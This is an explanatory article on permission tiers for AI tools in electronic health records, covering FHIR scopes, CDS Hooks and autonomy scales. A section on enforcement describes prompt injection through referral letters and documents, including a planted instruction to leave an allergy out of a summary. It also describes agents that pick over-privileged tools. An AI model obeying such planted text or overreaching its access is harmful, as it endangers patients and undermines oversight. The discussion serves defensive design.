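# Graduated access tiers for AI tools in electronic health records

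## What an access tier controls

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a clinic or hospital uses to keep patient records and order tests, drugs and referrals. AI tools now read these records, draft text for them and sometimes act in them. An access tier is a fixed level of permission that sets what such a tool may see and change in the record. A tool at the lowest tier receives no patient information, while one at the highest completes certain transactions itself, such as booking an appointment.

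### One visit through the record

A patient with type 2 diabetes comes in for a routine check. The doctor opens the chart and reads the current medicines, the allergies and the last haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. Reading the chart doesn't change it, though the EHR logs who opened it. After talking with the patient, the doctor writes a note. Once the doctor signs it, the note becomes part of the record, and later readers will rely on it.

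The doctor then selects a new A1c test and a higher dose of metformin. The EHR holds these as pended orders, which have no effect until an authorised person signs them. The signature changes the record and prompts the laboratory and pharmacy to act. Last, a receptionist books a follow-up in three months, which changes the clinic's schedule and makes the slot unavailable to other patients.

Software can take the same steps through FHIR, the standard format and programming interface for reading and writing health records. FHIR divides a record into typed entries, such as an Observation for a laboratory result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription, so a program can request one patient's latest A1c result and nothing else. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, includes this query as an example in its *CDS Hooks* specification. The specification describes how an EHR calls decision-support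 software at set moments in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart, selecting an order and signing it. Its sample pended order is a MedicationRequest for an antibiotic with the status "draft".

Write access is permission to create, change or delete entries in the live record. HL7's *Da Vinci* (2025), a guide to exchanging insurance requirements, lists these operations under the codes create, update and delete. Under the CDS Hooks rules, software making an update submits the whole revised entry, not only the changed fields. A tool that raises a dose therefore also resubmits the drug and the instructions, and can get those wrong too.

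Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, ranks actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, from read-only queries at the low-risk end to irreversible writes at the high-risk end. This ranking works for damage to the record but less well for privacy, because nearly everything in a chart is protected health information (PHI), which US privacy law protects because it could be linked to a person. A read-only tool can still disclose PHI, and no one can undo the disclosure.

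Many of the newer tools are agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling software tools. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), a post for the EHR vendors' trade association, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops. One request can therefore lead to dozens of reads and writes that no person chose individually. Being an agent does not determine a tool's tier. An agent with tier 1 permissions may take twenty steps to answer a question and still be unable to alter any entry.

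### The five tiers

| Tier | What the tool sees | What it produces | Who commits the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no patient data | A general question, with nothing about any patient | General information | Nobody; nothing enters the record | Explaining what a guideline advises on metformin and kidney disease |
| 1, scoped reading | Chosen parts of chosen records | An answer or summary on the screen | Nobody; nothing enters the record | Listing one patient's A1c results over two years |
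| 2, drafting | The material the text requires, such as a visit transcript and part of the chart | Text for the record or for the patient | A person, by accepting the text | A draft of the visit note |
| 3, suggested actions | The parts of the chart that bear on the action | A structured action, such as a pended order | A person, by signing it or carrying it out | A pended order for the next A1c test |
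| 4, approved transactions | The data that the permitted type of transaction requires | A completed change in the live record | The tool, after approval of each item or under a standing rule | Booking the three-month follow-up |

Tier 0 depends on the users as well as the software. A doctor who pastes part of a chart into the question box gives the tool patient data, even if the contract labels the tool tier 0. To keep patient data out, a hospital has to train staff or filter what they type.

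At tier 2, the safeguard is that a person must accept what the AI writes before it enters the record. One participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of agentic AI in healthcare, predicted "terrible mistakes" if AI documented patient histories straight into permanent records with no human oversight. The participant worried that errors that look minor in one note would, across enough notes, become serious for somebody.

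Drafted text and a prepared order both wait for a person's approval, but they belong in separate tiers because different things happen after approval. A wrong sentence in a note causes harm when a later reader believes it, while a signed order goes to a pharmacy or laboratory that will normally carry it out. *Read the Chart, Recommend the Action, Write It Back*, a blog post by the clinical reference tool vendor iatroX, similarly says that a draft note generally carries less immediate risk than a draft medication order, and that approval standards should differ accordingly.

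### Who commits the action

A tool may propose the same action at tier 3 that it would carry out at tier 4. The tiers differ in who commits the action, meaning whose act turns a proposal into an entry in the live record.

The message format in HL7's specification already includes this distinction. When the EHR calls a decision-support service, the service can return an action on a card as a suggestion, which the EHR typically shows as a button, and the change happens only if the user selects it. The service can also return the action in a separate list called systemActions, which does not appear on a card and which the EHR may apply without the user. The action follows the same schema in both places. The EHR decides whether to apply actions automatically, so the maker of the AI tool cannot impose tier 4 on a hospital by itself.

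Insurance is one use of the automatic route. *FHIR 37484*, an entry in the issue tracker of the standards body HL7, proposes system actions as the preferred way to return coverage information. This is a fairly mild use of write access, since the software attaches a payer's requirements to care that a clinician has already chosen.

In tier 3, a single click can approve more than the user notices. Under the CDS Hooks rules, a user who selects a suggestion selects every action in it, which may include deletions as well as new orders. A service can also mark a suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then pre-select it. This is still tier 3 because nothing happens without the click, but anyone evaluating such a tool should find out which actions each click approves.

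Tier 4 with approval of each item looks much like tier 3, and vendors may describe the two in the same words. At tier 3, however, the tool cannot complete the action, so a pended order has no effect if the doctor ignores it or the approval screen breaks. A tier 4 tool can complete the action once the approval step allows it, so a fault in that step lets the action through. Under a standing rule, a person approves the type of transaction and its conditions beforehand, and the tool applies them case by case without anyone reviewing the individual items.

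Roberts and Kowalczyk give two examples from colonoscopy scheduling. In the first, a generative assistant drafts a message about the referral, which is tier 2 work if a person accepts the message before it is sent. In the second, an agent could identify the eligible patient, check the required information, contact the patient, offer times, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags a problem. The message, the booking and the instructions are separate tier 4 transactions, and each needs its own permission.

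### Access and autonomy

Access is what the software can reach, and autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person's decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and operating environment. They define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A doctor who signs pended orders is roughly an approver, while a clinic manager who reads a weekly log of appointments the software already booked is an observer.

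AI tools with little autonomy often have wide access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a documentation agent connected to the health record, the imaging store and the referral network. The agent has little autonomy, since it only retrieves records, summarises histories, drafts notes and prepares referral letters, but the paper treats excessive access as the defining risk. Connectors to health records typically grant broad access, whereas an agent summarising one patient's cardiology history needs only the relevant part of that patient's chart. Having a clinician check every draft does not reduce this exposure, because the agent has already read the data before it writes the draft.

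A booking agent that schedules appointments without asking anyone has high autonomy but narrow access. It sees a list of referrals, the patients' contact details and an appointment calendar, and it doesn't need laboratory results, clinic notes or medication lists. Its likely failures are missed, duplicated or wrongly timed appointments rather than the exposure of whole charts.

The tier number mostly ranks a tool's authority to make changes. A booking tool at tier 4 may read far less of the record than a summarising tool at tier 1, so a hospital that approves only "tier 1" has not settled how much the tool may read. At every tier above 0, the hospital also needs to specify which patients and types of entry the tool may read, and how far back. Technical controls can then enforce these limits.

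### Published ladders

Researchers and companies have published many scales of this sort, mostly about autonomy. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, October 2025), a survey, sorts medical language models into four levels so that the tests of a system match what it is allowed to do. An L0 system provides information, and might explain what an MRI scan is. An L1 system transforms and gathers information, for example by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. An L2 system supports decisions, for example by advising on whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient. An L3 system is a supervised agent that assembles the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for sign-off.

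L0 and L1 correspond roughly to tiers 0 and 1, although L0 also includes simplifying laboratory reports, which would be patient data if they belonged to real people. L2 has no tier of its own. An L2 system reasons about an individual patient but calls no tools and does not change the record, so its access is at tier 1. A low tier therefore does not mean low clinical risk, because a doctor can follow bad advice from a tool that has no write access. Ye and colleagues also point out that clinicians using an L2 system must turn its advice into orders and messages themselves, which adds work and can introduce transcription errors.

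L3, the highest level on the scale, spans tiers 2 and 3. Its agents may prepare orders, messages, referrals and documentation, but a clinician must independently review these before they are executed. Agents that run pre-approved, low-risk steps without approval of each one would be in tier 4, acting under a standing rule. Ye and colleagues mention such agents only as a future possibility.

The iatroX ladder is the closest to the five tiers. Its steps are retrieve, summarise, suggest, draft and execute, and it places draft notes and draft orders on the same step. Other scales rank the human role more coarsely. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots and has three levels: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. Its lowest level combines tiers 1 and 2, since it covers both answers to a clinician's queries and pre-filled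 report templates. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) runs from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the AI works without human involvement and is labelled an "agent". That label can confuse readers because most AI agents are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes about another scale with the same top step.

PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, uses four levels of human oversight in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026): assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous. In February 2026, it placed most commercial products in the first two levels but argued that AI will deliver its full value only with progress towards the upper two.

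### Whether an official scheme exists

As of December 2026, we had found no common scheme of access tiers from a standards body or regulator. The five tiers provisionally combine the published ladders with the CDS Hooks distinction between suggestions and system actions.

The classification that informs US medical billing codes partly resembles these tiers. *The Taxonomy of Autonomy*, a page by the vendor Azodha, summarises its three levels of autonomous AI. At level I, the software draws a conclusion and a physician must act on it. At level II, the software initiates the action and the physician can override it. At level III, the software acts automatically and the physician must initiate any challenge to the result. If the action is a change to the record, levels II and III both belong at tier 4, because the change goes ahead if nobody responds. But the scheme classifies the work software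 does and sets no limits on what the software may read.

A discussion paper for Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed setting regulatory requirements by an agent's level of autonomy, according to PSL Hub, a patient-safety site that quotes the *Health Service Journal*. The commissioners advised that agents, like human professionals, should show they are capable over time before taking on riskier work. The government's press release on the final recommendations, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes staged authorisations, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model starts under close supervision and earns fuller authorisation through its performance in use. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reported in October that the government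 has accepted all 44 recommendations. These stages govern a product's route to market, so a hospital would still have to decide which entries the product may read or write.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* cites guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator on ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation. Under that guidance, some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. The main limits on such a tier 2 tool may therefore be the clinic's own.

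Other frameworks use different categories. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI issued governance playbooks in May 2026 with baseline controls that vary by organisation size, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. Roberts and Kowalczyk judge that US federal guidance and state laws are still catching up with systems that act instead of advising. A vendor's "level 2" may therefore mean advice on one scale and a queued order on another. A contract is safer if it specifies what the tool can access, what it produces and who commits the result.

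## Choosing the lowest tier that does the job

The lower a tool's tier, the less it can expose or damage when it fails. A hospital can work out the tier each application needs before it signs a contract, using this procedure:

1. Split the application into steps. Start a new step wherever the tool needs different data, produces a different kind of output or hands over to a different person.
2. List the data each step needs: which patients, which types of entry and how far back.
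3. Decide whether the output is text, a proposal or a change. Text points to tier 2, or lower if nobody will keep or send it. A proposal points to tier 3 and a change to tier 4.
4. Find out who commits that change today and how easily someone can undo it.
5. Give each step the lowest tier at which the application still meets its purpose.

The lowest tier that does the job depends on how the hospital words the tool's purpose. "Book follow-up visits automatically" requires tier 4, while "Every patient who needs a follow-up has a date for one" allows a receptionist, the patient or the software to make the booking.

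When judging how easily someone can undo a change, the hospital should count effects outside the record. A receptionist can cancel a mistaken appointment, but nobody can take back a message the patient has read or a tablet they have swallowed. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Roberts and Kowalczyk raise this problem with prior authorisation, the approval that US insurers require before paying for some treatments. If an agent submits a request that nobody reviewed, a denial may arrive a week later, and the care team may not learn of it in time to act.

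Each step in an application has its own tier, so an application with five steps at tier 1 and one at tier 4 should have tier 4 access only for that one step.

### What clinicians asked a reading tool to do

Usage logs offer one test of the claim that most applications need only the lower tiers. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users at Duke University's health system gave to Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. Scout searches one patient's record and returns a written answer with links to its sources. It shortened chart work in an earlier randomised trial. They used a language model to sort the tasks by what users asked for. The last column below applies the five tiers to their categories.

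| Operation | Share of tasks | What it includes | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 40.4% | A history, explanation or timeline | 1 |
| Retrieving | 15.9% | One or a few facts documented in the chart | 1 |
| Drafting | 15.7% | A note, letter, message or discharge section | 2 |
| Evaluating | 14.7% | A score, risk assessment, eligibility check or recommendation | 1 |
| Extracting | 10.9% | A set form, checklist or table, filled in without judgement | 1 |
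| Unclear | 2.5% | No identifiable request | – |

About 82% of the tasks needed only tier 1. The true share of tier 2 work may be higher than 15.7%, because the model was given only the users' instructions, not a record of what they did with the answers. If a doctor asked for a summary and pasted it into a note, the task counted as summarising even though the text entered the record. Messages to patients or outside parties made up 0.8% of the requested outputs.

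Scout could not write to the record, so users had little reason to ask it to place an order or book a visit, and the log cannot show how much demand there was for writing. It also handled one patient at a time, which rules out jobs such as working through a list of referrals. Administrative work accounted for 1.1% of tasks, but Duke opened Scout system-wide to physicians, nurse practitioners and similar clinicians, not to the staff who book appointments. Requests also varied by role. Among the registered nurses who had joined earlier, the most distinctive request was evaluation, at 43.4% of their tasks, while attending physicians asked for summaries about half the time.

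According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, Duke itself intends to go beyond read-only software by deploying cardiology agents that handle scheduling requests on their own.

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record in a chat window, was used in a similar way. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries made up 30.3% of queries and record review, such as checking for recent chemotherapy, another 27.6%. But a chat window also encourages questions rather than transactions, so this second log, much like the first, is a poor measure of demand for transactions.

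### What hospitals use AI for

Surveys cover a wider range of tools, including some that can write. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals about 16 uses of AI. The most common, used by 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software drafts a note from a recorded visit. AI was also used to predict inpatients' risks at 70% of hospitals, generate patient-portal messages at 42%, generate discharge summaries at 34% and summarise charts for nursing handovers at 33%. Tiers 1 and 2 can serve all five uses.

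Other categories are harder to place. Thirty percent of hospitals generated prior authorisations with AI, and 45% generated or suggested billing codes, but the questionnaire had no question about who submits the result. The 53% that used AI to "facilitate scheduling" may not need tier 4 access, because the questionnaire's examples were predicting missed appointments and forecasting the use of reserved blocks of time, and a tool can do both with read access alone.

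In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses among US hospitals with predictive AI. The share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. These figures show growing interest in administrative work, but predictive AI in this survey meant software that classifies people or scores their risk, and such software need not change anything in the record.

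The most common use of AI that US physicians reported, summarising medical research and standards of care, needs no patient data. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, 39% said they used AI this way. Thirty percent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts and 19% to draft replies to portal messages.

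Products built into the major EHRs fit this pattern. HealthTech's *A Guide to Common AI Features for EHR Platforms* (2026) mostly describes summaries, drafts, searches and predictions. One exception is a tool that detects when a clinician recommends a chest X-ray aloud and sends the recommendation to the EHR so that the order is placed. This is tier 3 if the clinician still signs the order and tier 4 if not.

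Low use of the higher tiers does not prove low need, though. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 43 US health systems in autumn 2024. Only 2% had fully deployed automated visit scheduling, but 52% were developing or piloting it. For prior authorisation, the figures were 15% and 59%. In a question about barriers to AI in general, 77% ranked immature tools among their top two. Many health systems evidently wanted software for these jobs but did not yet have any they were ready to deploy widely.

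The US Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 AI uses for 2025, of which it had deployed 138 and retired 72, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Such totals are little help in choosing a tier because they don't show what each tool may change.

The claim holds up well as a count of current uses, but a count gives every use equal weight. A single tool that completes bookings could save more staff time than several that write summaries.

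### The cost of too little access

Higher tiers are easiest to justify in administrative work, where the goal is to complete a transaction. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect clinical agents to be most valuable in the near term for jobs such as referral intake, prior authorisation and contacting patients who are overdue for care. Staff doing this work move constantly among EHR screens, insurers' websites and work queues. Many of the actions are reversible, and explicit policies can constrain them.

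In prior authorisation, an agent could watch for orders that need approval, gather the supporting documents, check the insurer's criteria, submit the request, track it and alert someone if it stalls. If the hospital limits the tool to tier 2, staff receive a well-written request but still have to submit it and keep checking its status, which may be more work than drafting it.

Sunil Dadlani, the chief information and digital officer at Atlantic Health in New Jersey, says in Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that technology creates value when it acts, which is also when the risk is highest. Dadlani said an agent that contacts patients about colonoscopies had cut missed and cancelled appointments by 40% in 30 days. This is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because it was a conference remark and no comparison group was described.

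The evidence on completed bookings is firmer for automated waitlists, which offer patients earlier appointments as slots open up, though they don't require AI. *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling* reports that at the 10 best-performing health systems, patients filled a median of 38.8% of the slots offered and were seen 36 days earlier. The median fill rate across all the systems was 25.0%. Staff could phone patients about every cancellation, but a slot that opens a few days ahead may go unused before they reach someone who can take it.

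A tool with less access can still help a great deal. Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, describe an AI phone agent at their own practice that was not connected to the EHR for booking or documentation. It took callers' details, answered routine questions and routed requests, while staff handled scheduling, record entries and prescriptions. The practice reports that its queue of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to under 10. This was a before-and-after comparison at one practice, and the numbers are hard to reconcile because the practice receives 400 to 500 calls a day but the platform recorded only about 64 encounters a day. Even so, much of the benefit probably came from answering the phone promptly, which requires no write access.

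Too little reading access can also cause problems. Before ChatEHR, Stanford offered SecureGPT, a secure web application in which staff could use patient data with several language models. It had no link to the record, so users had to copy and paste from the chart. Shah and colleagues say this limited its use for summarising long histories, and Stanford built ChatEHR partly in response. If a hospital offers no adequate tool, staff may turn to unapproved ones. Louis Jeansonne of Ochsner Health, another of the executives Lubell quotes, argues that people will use the approved option if it is effective.

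Stanford also measured how often confirmed flags led to action. One automation flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care, and 20% of those a user confirmed as suitable were referred. A similar tool flags surgical patients who might benefit from joint medical care, and the medical service saw 50% of the confirmed candidates. Some of the patients who were not referred or seen may have been missed in follow-up, but patients' wishes and clinical judgement surely account for others. Making hospice referrals without a conversation would therefore be a poor way to raise the referral rate.

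Hospitals can often reduce the clicking without moving to tier 4. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of small design changes that steer clinicians' choices, includes a study of platelet counts after transfusion. When the researchers changed the default in the ordering system, the share of patients with an order rose from 7% to 59.4%. It fell back to 7.5% when they reversed the change. Saving clinicians a little effort can therefore greatly change what they order, so a badly chosen default could produce many unnecessary orders.

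Another option is to let clinicians sign prepared orders in one place. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* describes a "pend and send" function in which the research team prepares referrals to a genetic counsellor and clinicians can sign them from their inbox without opening each patient's encounter. If signing still delays orders after a change like this, the hospital has a better argument for tier 4.

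There is still little evidence for commercial agents that complete administrative jobs. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative work. They gave every product they listed for appointment scheduling or prior authorisation their lowest evidence grade, meaning no peer-reviewed evaluation. A hospital can accept that these jobs gain most from automation and still ask for proof that a particular product does them properly.

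### Five applications

**A drug reference assistant** belongs at tier 0 because it can answer general questions, such as how reduced kidney function affects the dose of metformin, without a patient's chart. Vendors may also offer to look up the patient's kidney function. That lookup requires tier 1, and it may not be worth the extra exposure when the doctor already has the result on the screen.

**A pre-visit summary** needs tier 1 because the tool has to read the patient's history. The list of data it can read can still be short. In a Stanford pilot at an ear, nose and throat clinic, the software used one year of notes to summarise symptoms, medicines, imaging results and the reason for referral. The doctor reads the summary, and nothing enters the record. Using the text in the visit note is tier 2.

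**A reply to a patient message** needs tier 2. The tool reads the message and the relevant part of the chart, then drafts a reply for a clinician to edit and send. A clinician already sends these replies, which can't be undone once the patient has read them. If a patient asks about side effects and also asks to move an appointment, the tool can draft an answer to the first request and pass on the second, so it doesn't need permission to change the schedule.

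**A repeat prescription** needs tiers 1 and 3. The tool matches the request to the current medication list and checks when the patient last had a review and any necessary blood tests. It then prepares the renewal as a pended order for the prescriber to sign. Tier 2 isn't enough because the prescriber would have to copy the drug, dose and quantity from the drafted text into the order and could make a mistake. Tier 4 would remove the signature, and a pharmacy can't reverse a prescription once the patient has taken the drug.

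Refills are meant to keep the patient from running out of medicine, so tier 3 works only if someone signs the orders promptly. Espinosa and colleagues describe refill requests that were delayed or lost in their old phone queues, which put patients with epilepsy at risk of further seizures. An unsigned order can cause the same delay, so the clinic should assign someone to watch the queue before considering tier 4.

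**Appointment booking** is the only one of the five that may need tier 4, depending on how the patient books. At the University of California, San Francisco, patients who opt into Fast Pass receive offers of earlier appointments. *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* explains that they have 12 hours to accept and can schedule themselves through the patient portal. An AI tool that helped patients choose a time there could stop at tier 3, because the patient would confirm the booking.

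A caller on the phone has no button to click. If the AI only notes the preferred time for staff to enter later, another patient may take the slot, and the clinic then has to call back. Finishing the booking during the call meets the purpose better, but most of the call still needs little access:

| Step in the call | Data needed | Output | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours | General clinic information | Spoken answer | 0 |
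| Identify the caller and find the follow-up request | Name, date of birth and open requests | A match to one patient and visit type | 1 |
| Find suitable times | Visit type and clinic calendar | A choice of free slots | 1 |
| Book the slot the caller chooses | Patient identifier, visit type and slot | A new appointment | 4 |
| Send preparation instructions | The new appointment | A standard message from the EHR | None; the EHR does this without AI |
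| Pass on a request that fits no rule | Details from the call | A draft message that a scheduler accepts or rejects | 2 |

Only the booking step needs write access. The hospital can restrict that access to creating certain types of appointments and add further controls on each transaction. The agent doesn't need permission to cancel other visits, edit referrals or open clinic notes.

The hospital must also check that the data used for booking are correct. Rush University System for Health in Chicago found that an AI agent was giving out clinic hours that were two or three days out of date. Staff had been updating the hours through a chain of emails, and the agent used what was on file. At tier 0 this mistake misinforms a caller, but an agent with permission to book from the same hours could schedule patients when the clinic is closed.

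## Building the limits into software

If a booking agent is allowed to create appointments but not cancel them, software has to reject any attempt to cancel one. EHRs with a FHIR interface usually do this through SMART on FHIR, HL7's standard for giving an application limited access to a FHIR server.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the doctor in the diabetes visit asks an AI tool for the patient's A1c results over the past two years. The language model has no direct connection to the record. It outputs a structured call to a tool, such as "get laboratory results" with a test and a start date, and conventional software turns the call into a FHIR query:

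`GET Observation?patient=8471&code=4548-4&date=ge2024-12-05`

Here 8471 identifies the patient and 4548-4 is a standard code for the A1c test. Seven steps lie behind the answer:

1. The tool identifies itself. The hospital has registered it with the EHR under its own client identifier, and the tool proves its identity with a secret or a cryptographic key.
2. The EHR identifies the user. The doctor has already signed in, so the EHR knows on whose behalf the tool is acting.
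3. The EHR issues an access token, a string of characters that the tool attaches to each query. It usually expires within an hour.
4. The token carries one or more scopes, short codes for the types of entry the tool may read or write.
5. The EHR links the token to a patient. The doctor opened the tool from a chart, so this token works only for patient 8471.
6. The FHIR server decides. It checks the token, the scope, the patient and the doctor's own rights, and returns an error instead of data if any check fails.
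7. The server logs the tool, the user, the patient, the query, the time and the outcome.

Each tool needs its own client identifier. If two tools share an identifier, the hospital can't switch off one without the other, and staff can't tell from the log which tool did what.

The server repeats the last two steps for every query. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that access should be decided at each query. An agent chooses its next action partly from what it has just read, so nobody can know at sign-in what it will request later.

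### How to read a scope

A scope such as `patient/Observation.rs` has three parts, and a filter can follow them.

| Part | Options | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Context | `patient/` | One selected patient |
| | `user/` | Whatever the signed-in user can reach |
| | `system/` | No user; the software runs on its own, for example overnight |
| Type of entry | `Observation`, `Appointment` and so on | That type only |
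| | `*` | Every type |
| Operations | `c`, `r`, `u`, `d`, `s` | Create, read, update, delete, search |
| Filter (optional) | `?category=laboratory` | Only entries that match |

The read-only scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` lets a tool read and search one patient's laboratory results. The category filter excludes vital signs and smoking status, which FHIR also stores as Observations. Not every server supports filters, so the hospital should test that they work.

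The scope `user/Appointment.c` lets a tool create appointments wherever the signed-in user could. The tool can't cancel one, because cancelling means updating the appointment's status, which requires the `u` permission. Without the `r` permission, it can't look up existing appointments either.

Older servers support only `.read` and `.write` scopes, and `.write` covers creating, updating and deleting. A hospital therefore can't use scopes on these servers to let a tool add appointments without also letting it delete them. When a vendor sends its list of requested scopes, the items to question first are `*`, `system/` and any operation other than `r` or `s`.

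### The overlap of three permissions

A scope can't give a tool more than its user has. The effective permission is the overlap of the user's rights, the tool's grant and the task's limits:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ tool's grant ∩ task's limits

For the A1c question, the overlap might look like this:

| | Doctor's rights | Tool's grant | Task's limits | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
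| Patients | Everyone in the clinic | The patient whose chart is open | Patient 8471 | Patient 8471 |
| Entries to read | Nearly all | Laboratory results and medicines | A1c results over two years | A1c results over two years |
| Changes | Notes, orders and referrals | Draft orders | None | None |

SMART on FHIR handles what the tool is permitted to do and which patient is selected. The EHR's access rules determine what the doctor may do. Limiting a task further, such as to "A1c results only", usually requires extra software that issues a narrower permission for each job or checks the query before passing it on.

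The same rule applies when one agent hands part of a job to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an agent's authority as the intersection of all unexpired permissions along the chain from the person who made the request. A handover can therefore narrow the authority but never widen it. In a trial implementation, no handover widened authority in any test, and each decision took only a few microseconds, so speed is no reason to skip the check. The paper leaves testing with live agents to later work.

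The rule fails when the request doesn't identify the user. Suppose a tool reads charts through a hospital-wide `system/` account and a receptionist asks it about a patient's psychiatric notes. The server receives a request from an authorised tool and returns notes that the receptionist could not have opened directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone with less. A tool that needs a `system/` token must therefore check the user's rights, or have the EHR check them, before each query.

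### Why the prompt is the wrong place for a limit

A hospital can write "never place orders" in a model's instructions, and the model will usually comply. But it can make mistakes, and it may follow instructions in a referral letter, a patient's message or a scanned document as though the user had given them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob", which are data but could be mistaken for an authorized instruction.

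A limit enforced by the server works even if the model has been fooled. As the five-plane paper points out, an injected instruction fails if it requires authority the agent lacks, however persuasive the text is. If the token has no `c`, a hidden instruction to order a drug produces an error and a log entry. But the limit can't prevent misuse of permissions the tool does have. A read-only tool could still follow a planted instruction to leave an allergy out of its summary.

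The second place to set a limit is the tool list, the functions that the surrounding software offers the model. Many developers now build these lists with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to data sources and tools. An MCP server for health records sits between the model and the FHIR server. It might offer functions such as "get A1c results" and "find free appointments". It also holds the access token, so the model never handles it. If the list has no function for cancelling appointments, the model cannot request a cancellation.

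Short tool lists also help because agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a weaker one would have been enough. They also describe a coding assistant with a broad access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The token gave the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 with write access, in every project the user could reach. The assistant needed two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues.

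The tool list can't replace a narrow token, because an MCP server can use everything its token permits. If the server has a bug, or if someone else can connect to it, the short list offers little protection. Wei and Xiong report that 40.55% of the 7,973 live MCP servers in a 2026 survey offered their tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the authorisation method on which SMART is built, and every one had at least one authentication flaw. These were remote servers of all kinds, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in hospitals, but they are a good reason to test an MCP server's authentication before connecting it to patient records.

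Parkinson and colleagues also adopt a rule that no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to change something or send data out. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude many tier 3 and tier 4 tools, because a chart is sensitive and often contains text from outside the hospital. A hospital can come closer to meeting the rule by giving write access only to a component that never reads free text, such as one that only books appointments.

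### Saving a draft is also a write

The software has to store a draft until a person accepts it, and saving the draft in the EHR counts as a write. The scope `user/MedicationRequest.c` covers both pended and active orders. A tool the hospital has approved for tier 3 may therefore hold a token that would let it act at tier 4.

The server can reject any new entry from the tool unless its status is provisional. In FHIR, that status can be "draft" for an order, "preliminary" for a document and "proposed" for an appointment. The server has to enforce this rule, because if the model fills in the field, a single wrong word could make an order active. The hospital should also withhold the update permission (`u`), since an update could change "draft" to "active". A scope with a filter, such as `user/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft`, might also restrict new orders to drafts, but only if the server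 applies filters to new entries as well as to searches.

A separate endpoint, a server address that performs only one function, is harder to misuse. It could accept a patient, drug, dose and quantity, and always save the order as a draft. The tool couldn't make the order active because the endpoint would have no field for status. The suggestion cards in HL7's CDS Hooks also avoid the problem because the tool itself writes nothing to the record.

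The third option is a staging area outside the live record. The tool saves its drafts there and needs no write access to the record. When the clinician accepts a draft, the EHR saves it under the clinician's own account. In practice, though, clinicians won't use a staging area they have to open separately, and the chart may change while a draft is waiting. If another doctor has stopped a patient's metformin that morning, the software should catch this before anyone accepts a draft renewal.

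Drafts stored in the live record can also mislead people. A colleague may assume that a doctor prepared a pended order unless a visible label shows that AI did. A report may count draft prescriptions as real ones if it ignores the status field, so it helps to check which reports do.

A hospital can check where the limit is enforced. In a test copy of the EHR, an engineer uses the tool's own token to try to create an active order, bypassing the tool. If the EHR accepts the order, only the tool's own code is keeping it at tier 3.

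### What scopes cannot express

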